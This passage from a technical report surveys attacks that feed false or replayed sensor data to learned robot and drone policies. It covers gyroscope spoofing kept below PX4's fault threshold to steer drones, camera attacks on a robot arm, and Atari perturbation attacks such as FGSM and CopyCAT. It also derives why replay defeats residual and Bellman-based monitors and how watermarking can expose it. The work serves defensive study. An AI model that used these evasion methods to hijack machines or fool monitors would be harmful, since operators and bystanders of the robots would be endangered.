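| Cut frames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes from a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False instruction added | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The policies succeeded in 33 of 40 trials without an attack and in 12 of 240 under the six camera attacks. π0 accounted for 11 of those 12 successes. Failures included dropped objects, collisions and erratic movement.

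These results mostly match the simulations in direction but often not in size, though Lu and colleagues see strong agreement between the two. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT still had success rates between 81% and 98% under strong light projection, depending on the set of tasks. On the real arm, it succeeded in one of ten trials. Stripes from interference lowered π0-fast's success rate by at most seven percentage points in simulation but made it fail all ten trials on the real arm. The real task was different, and the policies had only an hour of demonstrations to adapt to it, which may have made them fragile. Still, a sensor attack can evidently look much milder in simulation than it is in reality.

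The effect of losing a channel, as in the microphone attacks, depends on whether the remaining inputs identify the task. In one set of simulated tasks, the same scene could go with several different goals, and removing the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.9% to 10.2%. In another set, each scene had its own instruction, so the images were enough to identify the task, and success fell only from 98.4% to 97.6%. Replaying an old instruction would presumably do most harm where the scene is compatible with several goals.

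As a defence, Lu and colleagues tried adversarial training, mixing attacked camera images into the policy's training data at a rate of 30%. OpenVLA improved most. Under medium-strength ultrasound blur, its success rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 66.6%. Performance on clean images fell by about 3% on average. The gains were uneven, and with cut frames OpenVLA still completed none of the long tasks.

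These tests took place only in simulation and covered only the kinds of camera attack that the policies had trained on. There is little reason to expect such training to help against replay, because it teaches a policy to work from damaged images and replayed images are undamaged.

*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) describes an attacker who uses computed visual perturbations to steer diffusion policies, not just make their tasks fail. These policies are imitation-trained networks that produce actions by gradually removing noise. The attacked policies include one on a physical robot. The attacker needs access to a policy's weights to compute the perturbations.

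### A learned attacker against conventional drones

In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim (2026) hijacked drones by exploiting a weakness in how the drones' autopilots combine sensor data. The attackers used reinforcement learning, but the targets, PX4 and ArduPilot, are widely used open-source autopilots with conventional controllers.

The weakness involves the gyroscope, which measures how fast the drone rotates. Its readings go almost immediately to the controller that stabilises rotation. A slower estimator is supposed to find any constant error in the readings and subtract it. No other sensor on the drone measures rotation rate, so the estimator has to infer the error from the drone's drift relative to its satellite position.

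Han and Kim compared a gyroscope error with an accelerometer error, both sized to have the same physical effect over the first second. In simulation, the estimator began to correct the accelerometer error after 0.14 seconds, and the drone strayed by 2.2 metres at most. The estimator took 2.5 seconds to begin correcting the gyroscope error, and the drone strayed by about 400 metres. As with the cart in the previous section, the harm depended heavily on which channel the attacker controlled.

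The attacking network observed the drone's motion and chose a new gyroscope error once a second. The error never exceeded 0.06 radians per second, well below the 0.15 at which PX4 declares a fault. The aim was to bring the drone from 220 metres away into a target region with a radius of 10 metres. Over 1,200 simulated episodes, the network succeeded 85.1% of the time when any altitude up to 120 metres counted. Success fell to 59.1% when the target was a sphere of the same radius.

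Simpler attackers did much worse, although Han and Kim gave them only 24 episodes each. A constant error in the right direction never reached the smaller target, because the estimator learned to subtract it. A hand-written rule that recalculated the error every second succeeded 20.8% of the time. The attack is closer to fabrication than to replay, since the false data respond to what the drone does. A recording would probably work poorly for steering a drone to a chosen place, though it might still be enough to crash one.

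Han and Kim also made seven flights with real drones, of two airframe types, with the target about 52 metres away. The attacked drone entered the target region on every flight. But the researchers injected the error by sending a software message over the drone's radio link. A real attacker would need to reach the sensor with sound, a laser or some other means. The researchers also lacked equipment to track the drone from outside, so the attacking network used the drone's own sensor data. The flights are good evidence of how a real drone responds to a corrupted gyroscope, but Han and Kim rely on earlier work to show that an attacker can corrupt one physically. In one earlier case, a device attached to a drone sustained an error of 5 degrees per second in flight, which is above the limit of about 3.4 degrees per second in Han and Kim's attack.

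### Where false data can enter

An attacker can interfere with a camera image at any stage before a policy uses it, starting with the physical scene. According to heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella*, researchers at the University of California, Irvine used a patterned umbrella to mislead the AI tracking systems of camera drones, drawing the drones down to where someone could capture or crash them. The attack required no access to the drones' electronics. It targeted AI trackers, not reinforcement learning policies. Showing a camera a screen with old footage would be a replay at the same stage.

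The next stage is the sensor, where light, sound or electromagnetic interference can corrupt the measurement, as on the Franka arm. The data may then cross a network. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes gaps in authentication that let attackers inject or replay commands to drones and falsify their telemetry. Learned policies may also rely on a network connection because a large model may not fit on the robot. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, the policy for the physical robot ran on a separate workstation and communicated with the robot wirelessly.

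The last stage is the host, the computer that reads the sensors or runs the controller. Stuxnet operated at this stage, and Langner emphasises that isolating the plant from outside networks did not protect it, because the malware could arrive on the laptops of contractors with legitimate access.

### What authentication and timestamps stop

Authentication lets a receiver check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it. Like encryption, it does not stop replay by itself, so the authenticated message must also include a sequence number or a timestamp. Unlike a sequence number, a timestamp also shows how old the message is, if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree.

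Checking only the order of messages does not prevent delay attacks. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who delays the rewards that reach a network while it learns two Atari games. They then assumed secure timestamps that would expose any reward used out of order. An attacker who delayed or dropped rewards but kept the rest in order was nearly as effective as before. The study concerns rewards in training, but observations have the same problem, because a late stream in perfect order passes an order check. The receiver also has to compare each timestamp with its own clock and reject data older than some limit. An attacker can still delay the data by up to that limit.

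The other limit is that a signature cannot protect data from changes made before it is added. SROS 2, the security layer of a widely used robot software framework, authenticates data only after the robot's software has published them. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes an attacker on the host who changes the data just before that point, so SROS 2 protects false data as if they were genuine. The proposed remedy is a trusted component at the sensor that signs each reading, together with a counter, at the moment of measurement.

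The table compares the two arrangements, assuming that the receiver checks the signature, the counter and the age of each reading.

| Where the attacker substitutes an old reading | Host signs: detected? | Sensor signs: detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene, such as a screen in front of the camera | No | No |
| Line from sensor to host | No | Yes |
| Host, before it publishes the data | No | Yes |
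| Network | Yes | Yes |
| Receiving program, after its check | No | No |

Stuxnet belongs in the last row, because the malware controlled everything the legitimate program received. Signing the sensor readings would have helped only if the signatures were checked somewhere the malware could not reach. In the first row, a camera facing a screen takes a new picture of an old scene, so the picture has a valid signature. Detecting this requires a check on the content. For example, a watermark adds a small secret signal to the robot's actions, and the effect of that signal must appear in genuine observations.

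Comparing several sensors is another way to check content. DroneXL (2026) suggests using satellite positioning, inertial or depth sensors to confirm the camera's readings as a defence against the umbrella attack, but warns that this is hard to fit into light consumer drones. *Seeing is Not Believing* considers it impractical for an attacker to forge consistent live video for several cameras at once. Replay weakens that protection because footage the cameras recorded at the same moment is already consistent, so an attacker who can reach all of them does not need to synthesise any.

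### How far the cases go

These cases show how attackers can get false data into real machines. They are much weaker evidence of how a deep reinforcement learning policy would respond to a replay. The Natanz program could not act on the recording it received, the drones had conventional controllers, and the robot arm's policies had learned by imitation and received corrupted images.

The cases also don't show how often replay happens. Researchers choose which attacks to test and on which systems, and a successful replay leaves records of a machine working normally. Someone submitted the replaying version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in 2007. According to Langner, the antivirus industry took about six years to identify it as malware, and could do so only with knowledge gained from later versions.

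## Theory of when a replay can be detected

To detect a replay, a monitor needs a mismatch between the replayed data and something the attacker did not control, such as the machine's present actions or a sensor that is still live. It cannot reject the data as implausible, because they were once true. Control theorists have worked out when such a mismatch exists for linear systems, and much of their argument also applies to learned policies.

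*Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) analyses a replay by an attacker who also sends the machine a harmful input. The attacker knows that the system should be in a steady state, but not how it works.

### The residual and the alarm

The system follows the equations

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+w_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k+v_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ the command, $y_k$ a list of $m$ sensor readings, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ Gaussian noise. The controller does not receive the state, so it estimates it with a Kalman filter. At each step, the filter predicts the state from the model. It then corrects the prediction by a gain $K$ times the residual, $z_k=y_k-C\hat x_{k|k-1}$, which is the reading received minus the reading predicted. The command is $u_k=L\hat x_{k|k}$, where $\hat x_{k|k}$ is the corrected estimate. The designer chooses $L$ to minimise a long-run average of squared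 deviations and squared commands, known as the LQG cost.

The alarm adds up the size of recent residuals. In the form given by Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, it computes

$$g_k=\sum_{i=k-T+1}^{k} z_i^{\top}\mathcal P^{-1}z_i$$

over a window of $T$ steps, where $\mathcal P$ is the normal covariance of the residual. Without an attack, $g_k$ has a chi-squared distribution with $mT$ degrees of freedom, so the operator can set the threshold to give any desired rate of false alarms.

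### When the alarm stays quiet

During a replay of all the sensors, the filter processes the same readings as it did during the recording, but it starts from a different estimate. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two predictions at the start of the attack, and $z'_k$ for the residuals of the recorded run. Subtracting one run of the filter from the other gives

$$z_k=z'_k-C\mathcal A^{k}\Delta,\qquad \mathcal A=(A+BL)(I-KC).$$

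If $\mathcal A$ is stable, the second term decays and the residuals approach those of the recorded run, so the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. If $\mathcal A$ is unstable, the term grows, and *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) states that the alarm will detect any replay that lasts long enough. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) extends the stable case to other linear controllers with internal memory by treating the recording as the output of a time-shifted copy of the system.

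The attacker's harmful input does not appear in the equation for $z_k$, because no live sensor reports its effect. The stability of the machine itself does not appear either. Suppose a one-dimensional machine's deviations grow by 10% per step when left alone, so $A=1.1$. Let the controller reduce this factor to $A+BL=0.5$, and let $1-KC=0.4$. Then $\mathcal A=0.2$, and after five steps less than a thousandth of the initial gap remains in the residual. Meanwhile, the machine moves away from the recorded run by 10% per step, so a machine that needs balancing falls over without triggering the alarm.

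In one dimension this always happens, because a working controller and filter make both factors of $\mathcal A$ less than 1 in absolute value. With several state variables, the product can be unstable even when the controller and filter each work properly. A detector that only observes the system can detect replay in this unstable case, although a designer would rarely want to rely on it. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) therefore goes too far in claiming that such detectors cannot detect replay.

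### The watermark and its cost

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is a watermark of the kind described earlier, drawn at random for each command:

$$u_k=L\hat x_{k|k}+\Delta u_k,\qquad \Delta u_k\sim\mathcal N(0,Q).$$

Live readings respond to the current draw, which only the defender knows, whereas recorded readings respond to an old one.

The watermark makes control worse all the time, whether or not anyone attacks. According to Liu and colleagues, it raises the LQG cost by $\mathrm{tr}[(V+B^{\top}SB)Q]$, where $V$ is the weight on squared commands and $S$ comes from the design of the controller. In return, a long replay raises the expected value of $z_k^{\top}\mathcal P^{-1}z_k$ from $m$ to

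$$m+2\,\mathrm{tr}(C^{\top}\mathcal P^{-1}C\,\mathcal U),\qquad \mathcal U=BQB^{\top}+\mathcal A\,\mathcal U\mathcal A^{\top}.$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is the accumulated effect of the watermark on the filter's prediction. Both the cost and the gain are proportional to $Q$, so doubling the watermark's variance doubles both. The watermark's direction also matters, and Liu and colleagues report that an optimal watermark can put all its randomness into one fixed combination of the inputs.

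A scalar example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose the normal residual has variance 1 and the watermark adds 0.5 to the variance of the sensor reading. In normal operation, the filter predicts the watermark's effect and subtracts it, so the residual's variance stays at 1. During a replay, the reading contains the response to the old watermark, but the filter subtracts the response to the live one, so both responses remain in the residual. They are independent, so each adds 0.5 to the variance, giving $1+0.5+0.5=2$.

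A doubled variance is hard to detect from one reading. With a threshold that gives false alarms 1% of the time, a single residual triggers the alarm about 7% of the time under replay. If successive residuals are independent, a window of 10 raises the detection rate to 31% and a window of 50 raises it to 89%.

### Comparing the residual with the watermark

The chi-squared alarm measures only the size of the residual. The defender can do better by checking whether the residual is correlated with the watermark. In normal operation the correlation is zero, because the filter's prediction already includes the effect of the command. During a replay, the observations lack the response to the live watermark, so that response appears in the residual with its sign reversed. In the scalar case, this gives a correlation of −0.5.

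Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, use both kinds of evidence. At each step, they calculate how much more likely the residual and watermark are under replay than under normal operation. They add the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, which they never let fall below zero, and raise an alarm when the total reaches $\log(\mathrm{ARL})$. ARL is the desired average number of steps between false alarms. As ARL grows, the worst-case average delay before detection approaches

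$$\frac{\log(\mathrm{ARL})}{D}.$$

$D$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, is the average evidence that one step provides. Work on illusory attacks uses a related divergence to measure how detectable fabricated observations are.

The table applies this formula to the scalar case, with one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average and a watermark whose effect lasts one step. The delays are approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit.

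| Variance of the watermark's effect | Residual variance under replay | Delay using size alone | Delay using size and watermark | Relative control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No detection | No detection | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 146 steps | 50 steps | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 45 steps | 23 steps | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 steps | 11 steps | 2 |

Knowing the watermark helps most when the watermark is weak, but detection is still slow then. At a variance of 0.05, the better test would need about 270 steps. Naha and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated four-tank system, where the detection delay rose sharply once the watermark's variance fell below about 0.29 on each input. They also point out that some systems take several steps to show the effect of a command. In those systems, the test must compare each residual with the watermark from that many steps earlier.

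Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, prove a much broader result, also for linear systems. They allow the attacker to control every sensor and report anything, including false data computed from a model. Under appropriate conditions, any distortion the attacker adds without being detected must have an average power of zero. This does not rule out a brief, large disturbance, because its average power approaches zero over time.

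Porter and colleagues extend the tests to linear systems whose equations change over time, such as a moving vehicle, and demonstrate them on a simulated vehicle. Their attacker alters only the measurements, as in a replay against a policy's observations. They guarantee detection only if the attack persists, and only in infinite time. In practice, they compute the test over a sliding window, which can raise an alarm sooner but without the guarantee.

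Watermark-based detection depends on the watermark staying secret. According to *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli's scheme fails against attackers who eavesdrop on the system and infer its model. Such an attacker fabricates observations instead of replaying them. A pure replay cannot adapt to the watermark, even if the attacker reads the live commands, because the recorded data are fixed.

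Other designs try to reduce the performance lost to watermarking. *DynaMark* trains a reinforcement learning policy to keep the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthen it when evidence of a replay appears. The defender can also mark the sensor data instead of the commands. *Chaotic Masking Protocol for Secure Communication and Attack Detection in Remote Estimation* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2024) adds a chaotic signal to each reading before transmission. The receiver, which knows the equations of the chaotic system, estimates the signal and removes it. Once the estimate has settled, the controller works with clean data and loses no performance. Naha and colleagues note that sensor marks in general may fail if the attacker can reach the data before it is marked. Signing data late has the same weakness.

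### A deterministic policy repeats a genuine history

The linear results rely on a known model, but a more basic argument applies to neural networks. The derivation here is this report's own. Take a deterministic policy $\pi$ without memory, and let an attacker record everything it receives during a normal run. Since $a'_k=\pi(o'_k)$, the history of that run is

$$h'=(o'_1,a'_1,o'_2,a'_2,\dots,o'_n,a'_n).$$

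As shown earlier, playing the recording back makes the policy repeat the recorded actions, so the history during the replay is $h'$ again. When $h'$ first occurred, every observation in it physically resulted from the action before it.

A test that uses only this history must therefore give the same result during the replay as it would have given during the recording. If the attacker picks a normal run at random, the chance of an alarm is exactly the false-alarm rate. If the monitor was already running during the recording and raised no alarm, it will raise none during the replay, provided it starts from the same internal state. A better model of the robot does not help, because the recorded run obeyed the laws of physics and is therefore consistent with even a perfect model.

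For the linear controller above, the chi-squared alarm behaves normally only after the filter's old estimate has faded. A memoryless policy has no old estimate, so the argument holds from the first replayed step. The controller of Mo and Sinopoli is a deterministic policy with memory, and that memory loses its information from the live observations provided that $\mathcal A$ is stable. A policy with a stack of four frames loses this information within a few steps. For a recurrent network, the corresponding condition is the incremental stability discussed earlier, which training does not guarantee.

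The argument assumes that the attacker replays every input, that the policy's weights have not changed since the recording, and that the monitor has no other source of information, such as a trustworthy clock. Each way to detect a full-state replay breaks one of these assumptions, uses randomness in the actions, or uses data from outside the replayed stretch.

### What can still expose the recording

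**The splice.** When the attack starts, the observation changes from a live one to the first recorded one, and no action caused that change. A monitor that predicts each observation from the one before can detect the change only at that step. Suppose the prediction error normally has a standard deviation of 1 and the alarm threshold is 3.29, which gives one false alarm per 1,000 steps. A jump of 5 then triggers an alarm about 96% of the time, but a jump of 1 does so only about 1% of the time. The attacker can keep the jump small by starting when the live observation is close to the first recorded one, and a robot that repeats a task provides many such moments. A close match is harder to find when many channels have to match at once, including the positions of people and loose objects.

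A test that averages over a long window can also miss the splice, because one bad step has little effect on the average. The monitor needs to test each step separately and must not cancel an alarm just because the following data look normal.

**Repetition.** If the recording loops, each restart is another splice. Repeated frames are also evidence of a replay, because sensor noise makes it very unlikely that a camera will produce two identical images. A monitor that stores a fingerprint of every frame could detect a replay from the first replayed frame, if the log goes back to when the recording was made. At 30 frames per second and 32 bytes per fingerprint, a day's log takes about 83 megabytes. However, an attacker can defeat an exact comparison by slightly changing a few pixels. The check is also of little use for sensors with few possible values, such as a stationary joint encoder, because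 their readings often repeat without an attack.

**Randomness in the actions.** A stochastic policy that receives $o'_k$ draws a new action $a_k$, which may differ from the recorded $a'_k$. The next observation $o'_{k+1}$ still results from $a'_k$, so a monitor with a good enough model can detect that the robot did not respond to its latest command. The policy's randomness thus acts as a watermark. Developers often train a stochastic policy and then deploy only its average action, which removes this evidence. They can restore it by adding private noise to the commands, though this reduces performance as described above. Parameshwaran and colleagues do this for a simulated robot arm with a camera, using a neural network to predict the images.

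The amount of evidence that randomness provides depends on how often the agent's new actions differ from the recorded ones. If a policy chooses one action with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.05, the new and recorded actions match 90.5% of the time, so fewer than one step in ten provides any evidence about a replay.

**A live channel.** Under single-channel replay, the combined history is a mixture of two runs, so the argument about genuine histories no longer applies. A monitor can predict one channel from the others and raise an alarm if the prediction and the reading disagree. Satchidanandan and Kumar describe earlier work that uses correlations between sensors to identify malicious ones, and class it as a passive defence because it adds nothing to the actions. A separate sensor that reports only to the monitor can also serve as the live channel, and can expose even a full-state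 replay.

### When the channels disagree

Checking consistency across channels can reveal a replay only if the channels constrain one another. The target coordinates of a reaching policy have no fixed relation to the arm's joint angles, so old coordinates are consistent with any pose. Even related channels can agree during an attack. In the UR5 study, only the camera is under attack. If the arm starts in exactly the recorded pose, the policy is deterministic and nothing disturbs the arm, the policy issues the recorded commands and the arm follows the recorded path. The old images then agree with the live joint readings at every step, unless the arm hits something that was absent from the recording, such as a person's forearm.

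The match is imperfect if the live cart from the earlier worked example starts at the recorded position but moves one unit per step faster than the recorded cart. A monitor can compare the position and velocity channels because the cart's position should change at each step by its velocity.

If the attacker replays velocity, the size of the disagreement equals the live velocity error. That error oscillates with growing amplitude, so the most damaging attack in the long run is also the easiest to notice. If the attacker replays position, the disagreement falls from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04 and soon disappears in the noise, but the cart remains 1.25 units from where it should be. The policy's response to the live velocity reading removes the disagreement but not the position error.

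Under a small constant push, some evidence of the replay persists. With the push of 0.01 per step used earlier, position replay leaves a permanent velocity disagreement of 0.0125. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent from step to step, the monitor has to average over 576 steps before the disagreement is three times the remaining noise. By then the cart is about 7 units out of place, so the attack can do its damage well before the monitor detects it.

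### Bellman deviation detection

A model-free agent has no equations for predicting its next observation, but it may have a Q-function, which Rani and Franceschetti use to build a detector. Their attacker, described earlier, fabricates states using a model estimated from $t_b$ steps of eavesdropping, though the detector also applies to replay.

The agent has learned an estimate $\hat Q$ of the optimal Q-function $Q^*$, and $\hat V(i)$ is the highest value of $\hat Q$ in state $i$. Each time it takes action $j$ in state $i$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $i'$, it computes

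$$d=\hat Q(i,j)-r-\gamma\hat V(i').$$

This is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the return the agent expected and the sum of the reward it received and the discounted return it expects from the new state. A single value of $d$ is not very informative, because both rewards and transitions are random. Rani and Franceschetti average $d$ separately for each state-action pair to get $\bar d_{i,j}$, and discard pairs with too few visits.

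Suppose the error of $\hat Q$ is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere. Without an attack, each average converges to a value between $-(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ and $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$, because the estimate for the current pair can be wrong by $\epsilon$ and the discounted estimate for the next state by $\gamma\epsilon$. The detector declares an attack if any average exceeds $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ in absolute value. Here $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper bound on $\epsilon$, so the agent does not need to know its exact error.

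An attack adds another term to the average,

$$(p_{i,j}-\hat p_{i,j})(r_{i,j}+\gamma v)^{\top},$$

where $p_{i,j}$ lists the true probabilities of the next states, $\hat p_{i,j}$ the attacker's estimates, $r_{i,j}$ the rewards and $v$ the optimal values of those states. The term is the error in the attacker's model, measured by its effect on expected return. Its smallest size over all pairs is the minimum value drift, $\Phi_{\min}$. Rani and Franceschetti use the minimum because the agent's policy might take it mainly to the least revealing pairs.

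The agent's own error can cancel up to $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ of the drift, and what remains still has to exceed the threshold. The detector therefore guarantees detection without false alarms, with a probability that approaches 1 as the agent collects more data, if

$$\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon.$$

With $\gamma=0.4$ and $\bar\epsilon=0.1$, for example, the threshold is 0.14 and the drift must exceed 0.28. Rani and Franceschetti call this an information advantage because the agent must know its environment better than the attacker does.

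If the attacker is active for only a fraction $\nu$ of the time, the genuine data dilute the drift and the condition becomes $\nu\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$. In the example, a drift of 0.7 satisfies this condition only if the attack is active more than 40% of the time. A late start does not affect the condition in the limit, because the period before the attack becomes a negligible share of the data.

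The attacker's model error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t_b}$, and the agent's error in $\hat Q$ shrinks in the same way with its own learning time, $t_a$. To keep its advantage, the agent must therefore learn for a time that grows linearly with the attacker's. Rani and Franceschetti prove that no detector can improve on linear growth. For their own, the required time is of order

$$t_b\,\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

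The factor after $t_b$ is about 9 at $\gamma=0.4$, the value in their experiment, but about 4 million at $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice in deep reinforcement learning. The formula leaves out constants, so only the ratio between these numbers, roughly 400,000, means much.

The experiment uses a random walk with 11 states, numbered from −5 to 5, and three actions: step left, stay or step right. The agent moves as intended 60% of the time and otherwise ends up one or two places off. The reward is 5 at the centre and falls to 0 at the ends. The agent first trained on five episodes of 1,000 steps and the attacker on one. The largest average stayed below the threshold without an attack and settled above it during an attack. Rani and Franceschetti then varied how long the agent and the attacker learned, with 1,000 trials per setting. A straight line separated the settings with high detection rates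 from those with low rates, as the theory predicts.

This is good support for the linear relation in a small environment, but the guarantee does not transfer to a robot with a camera. It assumes that the agent receives the full state and returns to each state-action pair many times, while a camera almost never produces the same image twice. It also needs a bound on the error of $\hat Q$ everywhere, which neural networks do not provide. Rani and Franceschetti leave deep reinforcement learning to future work. A deployed policy may have no Q-function or reward signal to test. The guarantee also holds as the attack becomes infinitely long, but a collision may take less than a second.

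The detector also misses any false observation that does not change expected return. In the random walk, states 3 and −3 have equal rewards and optimal values. An attacker could show the agent the mirror image of every true next state, and the averages would stay within their normal limits.

### Whether replay is the easier attack to detect

Rani and Franceschetti say in their introduction that replay is "easier to detect" than an attack by someone with complete knowledge of the system, because it requires no such knowledge. But when the agent's actions contain no randomness, their detector cannot catch a replay, though it can catch an attacker with an imperfect model. Recorded transitions come from the real system, so they carry no model error. As long as the current action equals the recorded one, $\hat p_{i,j}=p_{i,j}$ and the drift is zero. The splice still produces an unusual value of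 $d$, but its effect on the average vanishes over time.

The result changes if the policy is stochastic. Suppose the attacker replays a long recording of the same policy, and the agent draws its actions afresh. When the agent takes action $j$ in state $i$, the next recorded state follows from whatever action it took at that point in the recording. If rewards depend only on the states, the drift works out as

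$$Q^*(i,j)-\sum_{j'}\pi(j'\mid i)\,Q^*(i,j').$$

This is how much better or worse action $j$ is than the policy's average choice in that state. The test does not detect a replay where the choice of action does not affect the return.

In a state with two actions whose optimal Q-values are 1 and 0, a policy that picks the better action 90% of the time has a drift of 0.1 for that action and −0.9 for the worse one. Only the worse action's drift is large enough to meet the earlier requirement of 0.28, so only that action guarantees detection, once the agent has taken it often enough for its average to settle. The attack is thus detectable mainly through the agent's mistakes, which become rarer with good training.

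The table compares replay with fabrication on the assumption that the attacker falsifies every observation and avoids a visible splice, and that a fabricating attacker can read the commands except for any hidden random part.

| False observations | Deterministic actions | Actions with a hidden random part |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording | Not detectable from the replayed history | Detectable, because they do not respond to the random part |
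| Computed from an imperfect model | Detectable if the model's errors are large enough | Detectable from model errors and from the missing response |
| Computed from a perfect model | Not detectable | Detectable from the missing response |

Replay is easier to detect than fabrication if the attacker can read the whole command, including its random part, because fabricated observations, unlike a recording, can be made to respond to that command. Against a deterministic policy, replay is at least as hard to detect as any fabrication, and the attacker needs no model.

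## Simulation experiments with small changes to observations

The policy acts on a false observation whether or not a monitor notices it. Researchers have measured the consequences mostly for attacks that stay within a perturbation budget. The experiments in this section show how strongly trained policies react to their input, though none of them replays a recording. They also led to the main methods for making policies robust, which a developer worried about replay would probably find first.

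### Gradient attacks on Atari players

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues took the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from image classification and applied it to policies for four Atari games. The policy network, with weights $\theta$, turns an image $x$ into a weighting $y$ over the possible actions. The attacker assumes that the action with the highest weight is the right one, and uses a loss $J(\theta,x,y)$ that rises as weight moves away from that action. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attack adds

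$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

to the image. For each pixel, the gradient shows which direction of change raises the loss, and the attacker moves the pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within the budget would do more harm. Real networks are close enough to linear over short distances for the method to work, and it needs only one backward pass through the network.

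Tiny changes to the input add up because they all move the output in the same direction. The input here is four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. In a linear model whose weights all have the same size, changes with the right signs move the output 168 (the square root of 28,224) times as far as changes with random signs typically do.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of $\epsilon=0.001$ often cut the score by half or more. This happened with all three training algorithms that Huang and colleagues tried, although policies trained by deep Q-learning were the most vulnerable. Attacks transferred from one policy to another, as mentioned earlier, did less damage than attacks that used the victim's own weights.

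A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so saving the image in that format removes it. Huang and colleagues mention this to show how subtle the attack is, but it also means that an attacker on an 8-bit camera line could not deliver the change. Hussenot and colleagues point out that the attack writes directly to the agent's memory of recent frames.

Huang and colleagues also tried capping the total change over all pixels (an $\ell_1$ budget) instead of the change to each pixel. In Pong, this attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. For a given $\epsilon$, attacks that changed a few pixels a lot reduced performance the most.

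### Reused, timed and precomputed perturbations

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, looked for ways to perturb frames, or compute perturbations, less often. Their agent played Pong from 42 × 42-pixel frames, and the perturbation budget was again 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm. They reported that it was "equally effective" to compute a new perturbation for every frame or to compute one every tenth frame and reuse it for the next nine.

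Of the early results, this one comes closest to replay, but the attacker reuses only the perturbation and adds it to a live frame. The first method's failure fits the earlier result on the water tanks, where occasional live packets kept the feedback loop closed.

The timing of perturbations also matters. Kos and Song next perturbed a frame only when the agent's estimate of its future reward exceeded a threshold, which happens when it is about to score. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and did far more damage. Lin and colleagues (2017) also attacked only at chosen moments. Hussenot and colleagues report that this cut the number of attacked states to a quarter, but that the optimisation was generally too slow to run in real time.

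CopyCAT, the attack by Hussenot and colleagues, does all its optimisation in advance. The attacker first records 10,000 observations of the agent at play, then computes one mask $\delta_a$ for each action $a$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi\big(a \mid f(o_t+\delta_a,\,o_{1:t-1})\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_a\|_\infty<\epsilon,$$

with an extra term that keeps the mask's overall size down. Here $f$ builds the frame stack, as before, and the average runs over the recorded observations, so the mask has to work on any picture. During the attack, a second policy of the attacker's choosing looks at the real game and picks an action. The attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest frame.

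Hussenot and colleagues used masks to make a DQN agent (a deep Q-network) copy the actions of Rainbow, a stronger algorithm, on games where Rainbow scores higher. A successful attack would raise the victim's score, which random interference is unlikely to do. The masks made the victim take the chosen action more than 99% of the time, and its score reached Rainbow's. This needed a budget of about 0.04, or ten grey levels out of 255. FGSM, limited to the newest frame, reached at most about 75% agreement with the chosen actions on Space Invaders and never matched Rainbow's score. Even 85% agreement was not enough to match it.

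CopyCAT resembles replay in that the attacker only retrieves stored data at run time. However, computing the masks requires the network's weights, or at least several similar networks and the ability to query the victim. Under CopyCAT, the attacker's policy also reacts to the true state of the game, so control remains closed-loop and the attacker can correct for unexpected events, whereas in a full-state replay neither the attacker nor the victim responds to the true state.

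### The attacker's problem as a decision process

These attacks choose each perturbation for its immediate effect on the action. An attacker that plans ahead could do more damage by leading the agent through several harmless-looking steps to a state where one mistake is fatal. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard framework for studying such attackers, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

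An SA-MDP is a tuple $(S,A,B,R,p,\gamma)$. Five of these are the states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount of an ordinary MDP. The new element, $B$, assigns to each true state $s$ the set $B(s)$ of states that the attacker may show the agent in its place. The attacker is a map $\nu$ that picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. One step then runs as follows:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

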